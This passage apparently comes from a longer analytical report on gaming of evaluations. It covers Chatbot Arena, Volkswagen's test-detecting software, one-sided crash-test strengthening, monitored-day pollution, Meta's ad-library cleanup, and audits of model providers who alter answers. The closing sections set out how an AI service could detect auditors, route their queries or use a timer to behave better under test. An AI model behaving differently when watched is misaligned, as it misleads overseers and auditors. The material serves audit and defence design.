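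The two sides also disagree about whether private testing was open to everyone. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic labs and concluded that only some providers knew about the option. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024, that any provider may submit variants if there is capacity, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine. Even if every provider may submit variants, the policy favours companies that can afford to build dozens of them.

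### Access to the voters' prompts

Private testing also gives a provider data, because its models receive visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. LMArena accused them of understating the share of open models, which it put at 40.9%. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as "open". The paper gives 8.9% for models whose developers publish everything and 29.7% for those whose developers publish only the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which add up to 38.6%.

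To measure the effect of training on Arena data, the researchers fine-tuned a small Cohere model three times, varying only how much of the training data came from the Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena, using an OpenAI model to grade the answers.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
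|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The often-quoted claim that providers can gain 112% comes from this experiment. The figure is the relative rise from 23.5% to 49.9%, and it measures the effect of training on Arena data. People sometimes cite it as the benefit of testing many variants and publishing the best, which the experiment didn't involve.

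LMArena objects that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the result doesn't show a 112% gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena rankings. That correlation might not hold once developers train for the test, which is the problem Goodhart described. The flat MMLU scores suggest that the gain was narrow, but they don't prove it was worthless, because a model can get better at answering chat requests without learning more facts. The advantage could also last from month to month, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

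### Llama 4 Maverick

Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models that Meta released in April 2025, entered Chatbot Arena in second place. The entry was an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one Meta released for download. Outsiders who ran the released models on other benchmarks often failed to match Meta's figures, according to Briefly's *Yann LeCun*.

Meta denied that it had trained on test sets. Its executive Ahmad Al-Dahle attributed the mismatched results to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. In January 2026, the Financial Times quoted LeCun as saying that the team had used different models for different tests "to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*.

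These accounts are compatible, because a company can pick a different model for each test without training on any test items. In a hypothetical example, one variant scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in conversation, and another scores 65 and 78. If the company publishes 80 and 78 under one name, no customer can get a model that achieves both.

The Arena entry is the clearest evidence, because anyone who took its rank as a rating of the downloadable model was misled, whatever Meta intended. Differences between cloud services might explain uneven results elsewhere, but they don't explain why Meta entered a separate model. LeCun's account comes from a senior insider and supports the charge of selection across tests. But he was leaving to start his own company, as The Decoder notes, and his remark doesn't indicate how far any score rose. Testing 27 private variants gave Meta a chance to pick one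 that had scored well by luck. It is unknown how much of Maverick's second place came from luck and how much from tuning that voters preferred.

### Why image tests and Kaggle held up

Researchers had already looked for adaptive overfitting in older tests and found much less than the theory allows. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten. Developers had been using both benchmarks for almost ten years. The researchers repeated the original procedure for each test set as closely as they could.

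Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The newest models lost the least on CIFAR-10, where an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5% and the best recent one fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. The newest models should have lost the most if years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

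Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably harder. Both the original ImageNet team and the replicators had paid online workers to choose the photographs that matched each category. When the replicators built a test set from the photographs chosen most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. When they instead matched the rates at which workers selected the original photographs, it was 11.8 points lower. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that errors in estimating those rates had made the match inexact. After they corrected for this, about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. An auditor who attributed the whole drop to gaming would have been badly wrong. Still, Recht and colleagues acknowledge that reuse of the test might have inflated every model's score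 by a similar amount, which their comparison would not reveal.

Kaggle offers a cleaner comparison. It usually splits each test set at random, shows participants their score on the public part during the competition, and picks the winner by the private part. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions, focusing on the 34 scored by simple accuracy. In most of those, the average difference was within 2 points and as likely to be negative as positive, even though some competitions had tens of thousands of submissions. The five with larger gaps each had a very small test set, too few human subjects or a non-random split. Among the top submissions, overfitting typically accounted for less than one point of accuracy. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against overfitting.

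Several things seem to have kept overfitting low. Participants were trying to build good models, not to attack the test like Blum and Hardt's imaginary participant. Researchers also tend to publish only clear improvements over earlier models, a habit that *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle and that works much like the Ladder. The models were also similar. When two models make the same mistakes, a lucky set of questions raises both scores, so choosing the higher scorer adds little overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found this effect in image classifiers. Having many possible answers per question also limits overfitting, because a score then reveals less about which answer is right, as *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) showed.

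### Whether the same protection exists today

These protections only partly apply to commercial leaderboards. Many current tests are far smaller than 10,000 items. On the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a model that solves 80% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so the best of ten equally good variants could gain nearly 3 points by chance. The real gain would probably be smaller, because variants of one model tend to fail on the same problems.

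On Chatbot Arena, similarity between models gives much less protection. Different voters judge each variant on different prompts, so even identical copies can get different scores, as Cohere's two entries did. A vote also has only two or three possible outcomes, rather than a thousand categories. And a provider that publishes its top score doesn't have to wait for a clear improvement, whereas researchers following the leaderboard principle did.

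Kaggle and Chatbot Arena also create different incentives. A Kaggle participant gains nothing by fitting a model to the public part of the test when the private part decides the prize. On Chatbot Arena, the votes that helped a provider choose its model can also count towards the published score, which the provider can announce on the day of release.

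## Gaming inspections in regulated industries

Outsiders can seldom check how a commercial AI model behaves when nobody is testing it. They sometimes can with cars and air pollution, and researchers have documented several ways of complying only where or when someone inspects. Volkswagen's software detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. Some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that a crash test struck. Pollution dropped slightly around many American air monitors on the days when the monitors ran.

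### How Volkswagen's software detected a test

Before a new car model can go on sale, a laboratory runs it on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The car follows a fixed speed profile while instruments measure the exhaust. One standard American profile, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 km. Regulators publish the profiles so that independent parties can repeat the test, so manufacturers also know how fast the car will be going at each second.

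Volkswagen had a reason to want one engine to behave in two ways. Feeding exhaust gas back into a diesel engine reduces nitrogen oxides (NOx), a regulated pollutant, but produces more soot, which wears out the soot filter. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general, Volkswagen's filter could last only 50,000 miles in normal use, but the standard required 120,000.

In 2017, Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, reconstructed the mechanism from the engine software and from technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. The software kept a signal called the "acoustic condition", which was on during a suspected test and off on the road. It worked roughly like this:

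1. When the engine starts, the software checks air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil. The limits are so wide (−50 to 140 °C for the temperatures) that almost any start passes, and the signal turns on.
2. Once the car exceeds a set speed, the software tracks the time elapsed and the distance covered.
3. For each official test it stores two curves, the least and the greatest distance that a car on that test could have covered by each moment. If the real distance ever leaves this band, the software rules out that test for the rest of the drive.
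4. When it has ruled out every stored test, the signal turns off and the engine switches to its road settings. Too much time or too many engine revolutions also turns it off.

This design keeps the engine running clean until something rules out a test, because polluting during a test could expose the manufacturer. Some ordinary drivers therefore get a clean engine for a while, which does the manufacturer little harm. General Motors had used a cruder version in its Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the software treated air conditioning as proof that the car was on the road, and changed the fuel mixture to cure a stalling problem. That pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

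Volkswagen's version grew more elaborate over time. The documents from 2005 and 2006 contain no stored test profiles, those from May 2007 contain five, and those from 2009 contain seven. Software from December 2014 had ten, some loose enough to match many tests. For these, it added a steering check. Because a car on rollers doesn't need to be steered, the software treated the car as not being tested if the wheel stayed more than 20° from centre for over a second. By December 2014, California's regulators were already investigating Volkswagen's emissions.

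Contag and colleagues also built a program that searches engine software for such curves. It successfully analysed 924 versions of Volkswagen's software and found a potential defeat device in 406, of which 333 had at least one active test profile. In at least 247, the signal changed the settings that control how much exhaust gas returns to the engine. The supplier Bosch appears to have written the code, and the carmakers set its values.

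The diesel Fiat 500X used a much simpler mechanism. Its exhaust system traps NOx and has to purge the trap regularly, which uses extra fuel. The software contained one set of purging rules labelled for approval tests and another labelled "real driving". It stopped applying the approval rules 1,600 seconds after the engine started, and the trap then purged less often. Official tests are short, so a timer was enough. Fiat Chrysler had said publicly that its diesels had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test, which was arguably true in a literal sense because a timer doesn't detect tests.

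### How a road test exposed it

Repeating the laboratory test would never have revealed Volkswagen's software. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), measured the cars' emissions on the road. They didn't need to know how the software worked, because a real journey soon goes outside the bands stored in the software, the engine switches to its road settings, and the instruments record the difference.

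According to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, the researchers found raised NOx emissions in both older cars and newer ones with a different exhaust-cleaning system. When federal and Californian regulators demanded an explanation, Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings meant to run only during certification tests.

On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation alleging that four-cylinder Volkswagen and Audi diesels from model years 2009 to 2015 contained software that circumvented emissions standards, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, put the number of cars at nearly half a million. The EPA's *Learn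 About Volkswagen Violations* reports that they emitted NOx at up to 40 times the standard on the road.

### Strengthening only the side that gets hit

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, crashes cars and publishes ratings for buyers. In 2012 it introduced the small overlap test, in which 25% of a car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. The test imitates clipping a tree or pole, and it is hard on a car because the impact misses the main front structure. IIHS struck the driver's side, since every car has a driver and many have no passenger. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned the top rating, "good".

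IIHS then ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that it had rated good on the driver's side. *Small overlap gap* (IIHS, 2016) reports the results. "Intrusion" is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the space where people sit.

| Model | Passenger-side rating | Intrusion compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly more |
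| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more |

Six of the seven vehicles did worse on the passenger's side, but only four of them provide good evidence that the manufacturer had strengthened one side. IIHS thought the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests. The Encore lost its top rating because a dummy's head slid between two airbags, not because the structure was weaker. The other four had much more intrusion on the passenger's side. *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses* (Mueller and Nolan, 2016) identified greater intrusion as the main reason ratings differed across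 the sample. In the RAV4 the door came open, and in the Rogue the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

Looking at the cars did not reliably predict this. With the bumper covers removed, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, possibly because their makers had used stronger or slightly thicker metal on the driver's side.

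A further check suggests that the test itself caused the lopsided designs. IIHS also ran an older test, with 40% overlap, on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left also run the older test, with the driver on the right, so a carmaker selling worldwide has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, normally on the driver's side alone, and the RAV4 protected only that side well in that crash. This comparison covers only two cars, and IIHS's main sample contained only small SUVs.

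### Cleaner air on monitoring days

The US Clean Air Act requires every county to keep particulate pollution (fine airborne particles) below a national limit. By the EPA's 1993 figures, a monitor cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and about $21,000 to run one day in six, so the EPA lets many sites use the cheaper schedule. It publishes all the monitoring dates for the next year.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a satellite to check air pollution on the five days in six when ground monitors were off. The satellite passed over each area at about 10:30 every morning and estimated the quantity of particles in the air from how they scatter and absorb sunlight. Zou compared readings from monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites on the one-in-six schedule between 2001 and 2013. Weather and traffic have no six-day cycle, so without gaming, pollution should be about the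 same on both kinds of day.

Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, about as large as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days barely differed from one another. Several comparisons support the view that the monitors caused the gap:

- Around sites that ran every day, pollution did not follow the six-day calendar.
- More than 800 sites measured other pollutants, mostly on the six-day schedule, but with no legal limit attached. There was no gap around them either.
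- At 490 sites that closed, the gap was about 2.1% beforehand and vanished afterwards. Pollution rose on what had been monitoring days and hardly changed on the others.

The closures also suggest that polluters were cutting back on monitored days and not simply moving their emissions to the next day.

If particles at ground level follow the satellite readings, the average gap of 1.6% means that a monitor that samples only the cleaner days would understate average pollution by about 1.3%. But Zou found that the gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and was close to zero when the air had recently been clean. The distortion was therefore largest in the places and months where it could affect whether a county passed. With a 7% gap, a true average of 15 would be recorded as about 14.2.

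It is less clear who was responsible. The EPA judges counties, not individual factories, and a county that fails faces stricter rules for its industry and can lose highway funding. Local air agencies see last month's monitoring results, but factories usually don't. Zou therefore looked at public advisories, which the agencies control directly and which ask people to drive less and save energy when the air is bad. Agencies were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Zou estimates that this affected about 100 of 6,232 advisories in ten years.

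A hundred advisories are too few to explain a gap averaged over more than a thousand sites, so most of the response probably came through channels that Zou could not observe. One clue is that large gaps were more common in counties where many people worked in wood products. Wood products plants run at about 60% of capacity and can shift work between days, which a coal power station running around the clock can't easily do. This correlation between counties doesn't show that any particular plant cut back or that an official asked it to.

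### Deception, broken rules and real improvement

Only Volkswagen's case clearly involved deception. The company sold the cars as compliant, knowing that their software produced test results that did not hold on the road. The law also prohibited the software as a defeat device. US rules define a defeat device as one that makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with exceptions such as starting the engine or protecting the vehicle from damage.

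Other carmakers relied on similar exceptions. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models in real-world driving. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard, according to an article from the University of Michigan. The manufacturers claimed that their devices were exempt and did not hide them. Whether they were breaking the rules depended on how broadly a regulator interpreted the exemption.

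The carmakers who strengthened only the driver's side of their SUVs broke no rule, and it would be hard to call them deceptive. David Zuby, then IIHS's chief research officer, said "we encouraged them to do that in the short term". The institute wanted quick improvements to as many vehicles as possible. Buyers could still be misled if they assumed a good rating covered the front passenger as well as the driver. IIHS counted more than 1,600 front-seat passenger deaths in frontal crashes in 2014.

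Drivers did benefit, so the rise in ratings was not all inflation. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that, compared with drivers of poor-rated vehicles, drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes and drivers of acceptable-rated vehicles were 11% less likely, after allowing for the driver's age and sex, the type and weight of the vehicle, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Other differences between the vehicles could account for some of this.

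In the air pollution case, Zou presents no evidence that anyone broke a rule by polluting less on monitored days. A local agency might defend its advisories as a public service. The air was cleaner on those days, and the monitors recorded it correctly. But only one day in six was monitored, so the official average made the air seem cleaner than it usually was.

Fines might deter cheating like Volkswagen's, but they would not affect the SUV makers, who were responding to the test as published, so IIHS had to change the test.

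### What the reforms fixed and what they left open

In response to defeat devices, the European Union required new models from 2017 to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments, as well as the laboratory test. A road trip has no fixed speed profile, so Volkswagen's method of detecting a test would not work. However, the road limit was at first looser than the laboratory limit, and the rules still have to define a valid trip by conditions such as temperature, altitude and driving style. A manufacturer can tune an engine to meet the limit within those conditions and let it pollute more outside them.

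IIHS added a passenger-side rating in 2017, and required a good or acceptable result for its highest award in 2018. In April 2018, five of seven small SUVs earned a good passenger-side rating, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018), compared with one of seven in 2016. AutoGuide's *IIHS Evaluates Seven Small SUVs in New Crash Test* (2018) reported that the other two were the Mitsubishi Outlander Sport, rated marginal, and the Ford Escape, rated poor. The 2016 and 2018 tests covered different sets of models, so the change is not a clean measure of progress. None of the first midsize cars that IIHS rated in 2017 had poor or marginal structures, according to The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017). Either those cars never had weak passenger-side structures or their makers had already fixed them.

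IIHS had also considered choosing which side to test at random. It does this in its roof-strength test, so manufacturers have to strengthen both sides, and a spokesman said it might do the same in the small overlap test, Mays reports in *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*. A random choice costs no more than a fixed one, because IIHS still crashes each model only once. But a single crash measures only one side, and two models might be rated on different sides. Rating each side separately requires an extra crash but gives buyers more information.

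Neither approach protects people whom the test leaves out. In 2022 IIHS added a rear-seat dummy to its older frontal crash test, after protection in the back seat had fallen behind protection in the front.

Ratings can also stop separating good cars from mediocre ones because nearly every car earns the top rating. When IIHS introduced its side-impact test in 2003, about one model in five earned a good rating. Years later, all 20 small SUVs in one group had good ratings, but their scores varied widely in a tougher version of the test, according to IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*. The new test was more severe, so the spread does not measure gaming, but it shows that the old rating had become little help to buyers comparing these cars.

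Running air monitors more often seems to reduce gaming. Around sites that ran every third day, Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero, although some gaming persisted at sites far from any daily monitor. A random schedule is hard to arrange because someone local has to know the dates to collect the filters and send them to a laboratory, and local government is one of the parties with a reason to game the schedule. Continuous monitors avoid this problem, but at the rate of change Zou observed, the network for fine particles would not become fully continuous until 2035.

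Continuous monitoring can still miss pollution if a monitor is off when the air is bad. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors were more likely to miss readings on days when local governments had forecast bad air. People suspected officials of shutting down one monitor in Jersey City during a 2013 traffic jam, and its sampling rate fell by 33% on pollution-alert days. The study also found clusters of monitors with similar behaviour in 14 metropolitan areas, among more than 1,300 monitors across the country. The timing of the missing readings is suspicious, but it doesn't show who caused them or why. A regulator who moves to continuous monitoring therefore also needs a rule for missing data, so that missing readings aren't treated as clean ones.

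### What carries over to AI

An AI provider can change its product after a test far more easily than a carmaker can. Carmakers can't cheaply thicken the metal in SUVs they have already sold, although Volkswagen could revise its engine software. A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it overnight under the same name. An audit result therefore applies only to the version tested, and customers who rely on it later need some assurance that the provider is still serving that version.

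AI systems can also respond to each query separately. Volkswagen's software had to infer a test from speed and distance, and it needed time to rule one out. An AI provider can see which account sent a request, its text and what came before it. Providers that recognise an auditor's queries can route them to a better model without training any model to detect tests. The one-sided design of Fiat's timer would also work here. For example, a service could give every new account its most careful model for the first 1,000 requests, then switch to a cheaper one. An auditor who opened a new account and sent 500 questions would never test the cheaper model.

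A provider can improve only what a test covers, even if its system can't detect the test. If a published safety test contains only English prompts, the provider may fix the English failures first and leave the same failures in Swahili, much as carmakers improved the driver's side first.

An AI auditor's main advantage is that software is easy to copy and retest. Each crash test wrecks a car, and IIHS based its 2016 warning on seven models. An auditor with a copy of an AI model can run thousands of test variations overnight, including translated prompts, longer conversations and requests that look like ordinary customer traffic. The auditor can also start every copy from the same state and change one condition at a time, which would help isolate what triggers a change in behaviour. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* page describes a seven-step method for cars that also varies the test and looks for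 suspicious changes in behaviour, without reading the code.

Repeating a test helps only if the conditions vary. The copy being tested also has to be the system that customers use, including any filters or routing around it, because a mechanism that changes the system's behavior during tests may be outside the model.

Reading the software directly worked well for cars. Contag and colleagues' program took less than two minutes on average to check one version, at least a hundred times faster than a test on rollers. But it searched for a known kind of detector, one that compares a drive with official test profiles, so it would have missed Fiat's timer. The researchers also had Bosch's documents, which named the variables and showed how they fitted together. An auditor could similarly search the ordinary code around an AI model for, say, a rule that treats certain accounts differently. The model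 itself is much harder to inspect, because anything it has learned about recognising tests is spread across billions of unlabelled numbers.

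## Giving the auditor different answers from the customer

In 2024, Japanese regulators were unhappy about the many scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some with fake celebrity endorsements made by AI. Meta, which owns both platforms, feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. In December 2025, Reuters used internal Meta documents to describe how the company responded.

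### Meta's Ad Library

Meta's Ad Library is a public database where anyone can search the company's ads by keyword. Meta staff realised that Japanese regulators were searching it as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams. The staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library most often searched to find scam ads. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted fraudulent-looking ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. They wrote that they wanted to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

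Within a few months, staff reported finding fewer than 100 scam ads in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said that fraudulent ads were already decreasing, and Japan did not introduce the verification rule. That saved Meta a lot of money, as it had estimated that verifying all its advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion and that blocking the unverified ones could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%.

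Meta then used the tactic in other countries, making a list for each one of the keywords regulators were likely to search. It also changed the library so that every new search triggered a fresh check of the ads it returned. Searches now showed only active ads by default, so scam ads that Meta had already blocked no longer appeared.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said removing scam ads was not misleading. The company deletes them from its platforms as well as from the library, and he argued that fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platforms. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater".

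### Whether the clean-up was gaming

Regulators wanted Meta to remove scam ads, and the ads it deleted disappeared for everyone, whereas Volkswagen's software cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. But a real improvement can still be much smaller than it appears in the test. Suppose 10,000 scam ads are running and the copied searches return 1,000 of them. Deleting those 1,000 removes every scam from the regulators' results, but only a tenth of the scams from the platform.

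Stone's argument works for searches that nobody has prepared for, but not for the copied searches, because staff had already cleaned up those results. Measuring the gaming gap would require comparing the copied searches with new ones of the same kind, and nobody has published such a comparison.

Stone also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. This is better evidence of real improvement because it doesn't depend on search terms. But the figure is Meta's own, and it depends on how easily users can report scams. The European Commission said in preliminary findings that Meta had not given users adequate tools for reporting them, according to Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026). Meta rejects the findings.

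The internal documents are strong evidence of motive, since staff described their work as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams. Together with the choice of searches, this makes gaming the most likely explanation, although nobody outside Meta can tell how large the effect was. A consumer group also cites the tactic in its lawsuit against Meta, but the complaint isn't independent confirmation because it relies heavily on Reuters' reporting (Lennett, 2026, *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Profiting From Widespread Fraud On Its Platforms*).

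A regulator could make this kind of preparation much harder by asking for a random sample of all ads shown in Japan, or inventing new search terms each time.

Meta showed regulators what it showed anyone else who typed the same words. A company whose product is a model can go further and change only the answers it sends to the auditor.

### How few answers a provider has to change

Suppose a regulator runs a black-box audit to check whether a lender's model treats men and women equally. The regulator sends the lender 400 loan applications, half from men and half from women, and sees only whether the model approves each one.

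A common measure in such audits is the demographic parity gap, which is the approval rate in one group minus the approval rate in the other. It does not account for whether the applicants could repay. The regulator sets a tolerance, and the lender passes if the size of the gap does not exceed it.

Say the model approves 120 of the 200 men (60%) and 98 of the 200 women (49%). The gap is 0.11, and the tolerance is 0.10, so the lender should fail. If the lender changes two of the women's rejections to approvals in the answers it gives the auditor, the women's rate rises to 50% and it passes without changing any decisions for its real customers.

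Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, derive the general rule. Changing one answer in a group of n people moves that group's approval rate by 1/n, so each change has the most effect in the smaller group. The minimum number of changes is therefore

(true gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group,

rounded up. In the lender's case that is 0.01 × 200 = 2.

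Cheating is easier when the groups differ in size. If only 40 of the 400 applications come from women, one changed answer moves the women's rate by 2.5 percentage points. Hiding an excess of 5 percentage points then takes two changes, compared with ten when the groups are equal.

The same rule works for some other fairness measures, but the groups being compared may be smaller. Equal opportunity, for example, compares approval rates only among people who deserve approval, such as applicants who would repay the loan. If half of each group would repay, the comparison covers 100 people from each group, and changing one answer hides an excess of 0.01.

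In a larger audit, the lender would have to change more answers, but not a larger share of them. With 4,000 applications, it would have to change 20 answers, which is still 0.5%.

### Catching the changes with verification queries

An auditor can mix in verification queries, for which it already knows the real model's answers. If the provider changes one of those answers, the auditor can detect the change.

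Suppose the provider changes m of the n answers, and the auditor has included k verification queries. The provider may recognise some of these and leave them alone, so let q be the probability that it doesn't recognise a given one. The chance of catching the provider is then

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k.

With two changes in 400 answers, five verification queries and q = 0.8, the chance is only 2%. The auditor would need about 173 verification queries, more than two-fifths of the audit, for an even chance.

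The real model's answers are also hard to obtain. Godinot and colleagues suggest paying people to label the cases or querying the provider's public service. Labellers can supply the right answers, but even a model that hasn't been manipulated will sometimes be wrong, and an auditor who relied on the labels would mistake those errors for manipulation. Querying the public service gives the model's actual answers, if the provider doesn't recognise the auditor's account. But a provider that logs every question can repeat its earlier answers when the same questions arrive in the official audit.

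An auditor that could ask all 400 questions anonymously wouldn't need an official audit, but for many systems this isn't possible. For example, a regulator can't easily apply for 400 loans under invented names.

### Replacing the model after the audit

A provider can also give the auditor truthful answers and change the model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* The provider must keep its answers to the audit questions the same, because the auditor could ask them again, but it may change its answers to everything else.

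Suppose the provider can use a model flexible enough to produce any set of answers. After the audit, it could approve everyone in one group whom the auditor didn't ask about and reject everyone like that in the other group, or do the reverse. The distance between the largest and smallest possible gaps is then

2 − (share of one group that the auditor asked about + share of the other group).

Before the audit, the gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1, a range of 2. Asking about 10% of all possible cases in each group narrows the range only to 1.8, and narrowing it to 0.1 requires asking about 95% of them. The range depends only on the share of each group the auditor asks about, so choosing the questions cleverly works no better than drawing them at random.

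Many real models are less flexible than this. The 2024 study tested linear models, perceptrons (simple neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees (many small trees combined), in 500 settings overall. On the two larger of its three datasets, the settings that gave the most accurate models also left little room for this trick.

But a dishonest provider could choose other settings. In most cases, switching from the most accurate settings to the hardest to audit lowered accuracy by less than 1%. That figure is for the best model available under the new settings, though, and a provider that used the flexibility to discriminate as much as possible might lose much more accuracy. The study still shows that when a model is flexible enough, agreement on the audited questions is weak evidence of agreement on the rest. The researchers want regulators to have more than black-box access.

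### What the auditor knows privately

An auditor may have its own information about what the answers should look like. In the lending case, this might be a set of old applications with a record of who repaid. If the lender's answers disagree with the record much more often than a good model's would, the lender may have altered its answers.

The auditor has to keep this information private. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues proved in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) that a provider that knows which answers the auditor would find believable can always choose answers that are both believable and fair. The proof assumes only that such answers exist. If none did, the auditor could call the model unfair without asking it any questions.

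Private labels help, but the auditor can't be too strict, because honest models make mistakes too. In the experiments, they disagreed with the labels in roughly 10% to 20% of cases. The auditor therefore has to allow for some disagreement, and a provider can hide its changes within that allowance.

Suppose the auditor has labels for 1,000 people, 500 in each of two groups, and accepts answers that disagree with up to 15% of the labels. The provider's real model disagrees with 12%, so the provider can turn 30 correct answers into wrong ones without exceeding the limit. Those 30 changes hide a gap of 0.06 (30/500) between the groups. The provider can hide a larger gap if some of its changes correct the model's mistakes.

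Garcia Bourrée and colleagues measured how much unfairness a provider could hide, using photographs of celebrities and census data from Minnesota. They adapted four standard methods for making models fairer, which a cheating provider can apply only to the auditor's questions while leaving its real model unchanged. This hid differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups, and usually nearly all of the original model's unfairness.

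The researchers then gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labelled examples and set the limit at the error rate of the best model they had trained. In one of the four cases they plotted, predicting whether a person in a photograph was smiling, the provider could hide almost no unfairness once the auditor had enough labels. That task is easy, so good models all have similar, low error rates and the auditor can set a strict limit. In the other three cases, the provider could still hide some unfairness however many labels the auditor had. With a limit set this way, the auditor may also accuse an honest provider whose model is slightly worse than the best one.

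Detection also depends on the size of the gap between the groups in the labels. If there is no gap, a provider that alters as few answers as possible stays close to the labels, and the auditor has no chance of detecting the changes. The method works better when the gap is large, because a provider claiming to have none must then contradict many of the labels.

### Hiding the sample inside a larger set

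In an ordinary audit, the provider can see exactly which answers count. Godinot and colleagues' 2026 paper proposes an oblivious protocol, in which it can't. For the lender, the protocol would work like this:

1. The regulator and the lender agree on a candidate set of 2,000 applications.
2. The lender runs its model on all 2,000 and sends the regulator a digest, a short code calculated from the answers. The digest doesn't reveal the answers, but it commits the lender to them, because the regulator can later check its results against it.
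3. The regulator picks 400 applications at random and retrieves the lender's answers to them by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that doesn't reveal which ones it picked.
4. The regulator calculates the gap and checks any verification queries in the sample.

Private information retrieval relies on a type of encryption that lets one party do arithmetic on numbers it can't read. Suppose the lender's answers to four applications are 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means approval, and the regulator wants the third. The regulator encrypts each number in the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends the results to the lender. The lender multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds up the products. The total is an encrypted 1, the answer to the third application, which only the regulator can decrypt. All four encrypted numbers look random to the lender.

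The researchers timed one retrieval at about 1 millisecond for a database of 128 kibibytes, which can hold about a million yes/no answers. Running the model on 2,000 cases instead of 400 adds more computation than the retrieval does. The addition is trivial for a credit model but could be expensive for a language model writing long answers.

In a fully private audit, the provider would run its model on encrypted questions, so the two sides wouldn't need to agree on a candidate set. But running a neural network on encrypted questions takes at least one large calculation per layer and often requires changes to the model, while retrieving a stored answer takes only one light calculation.

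### How much harder the protocol makes cheating

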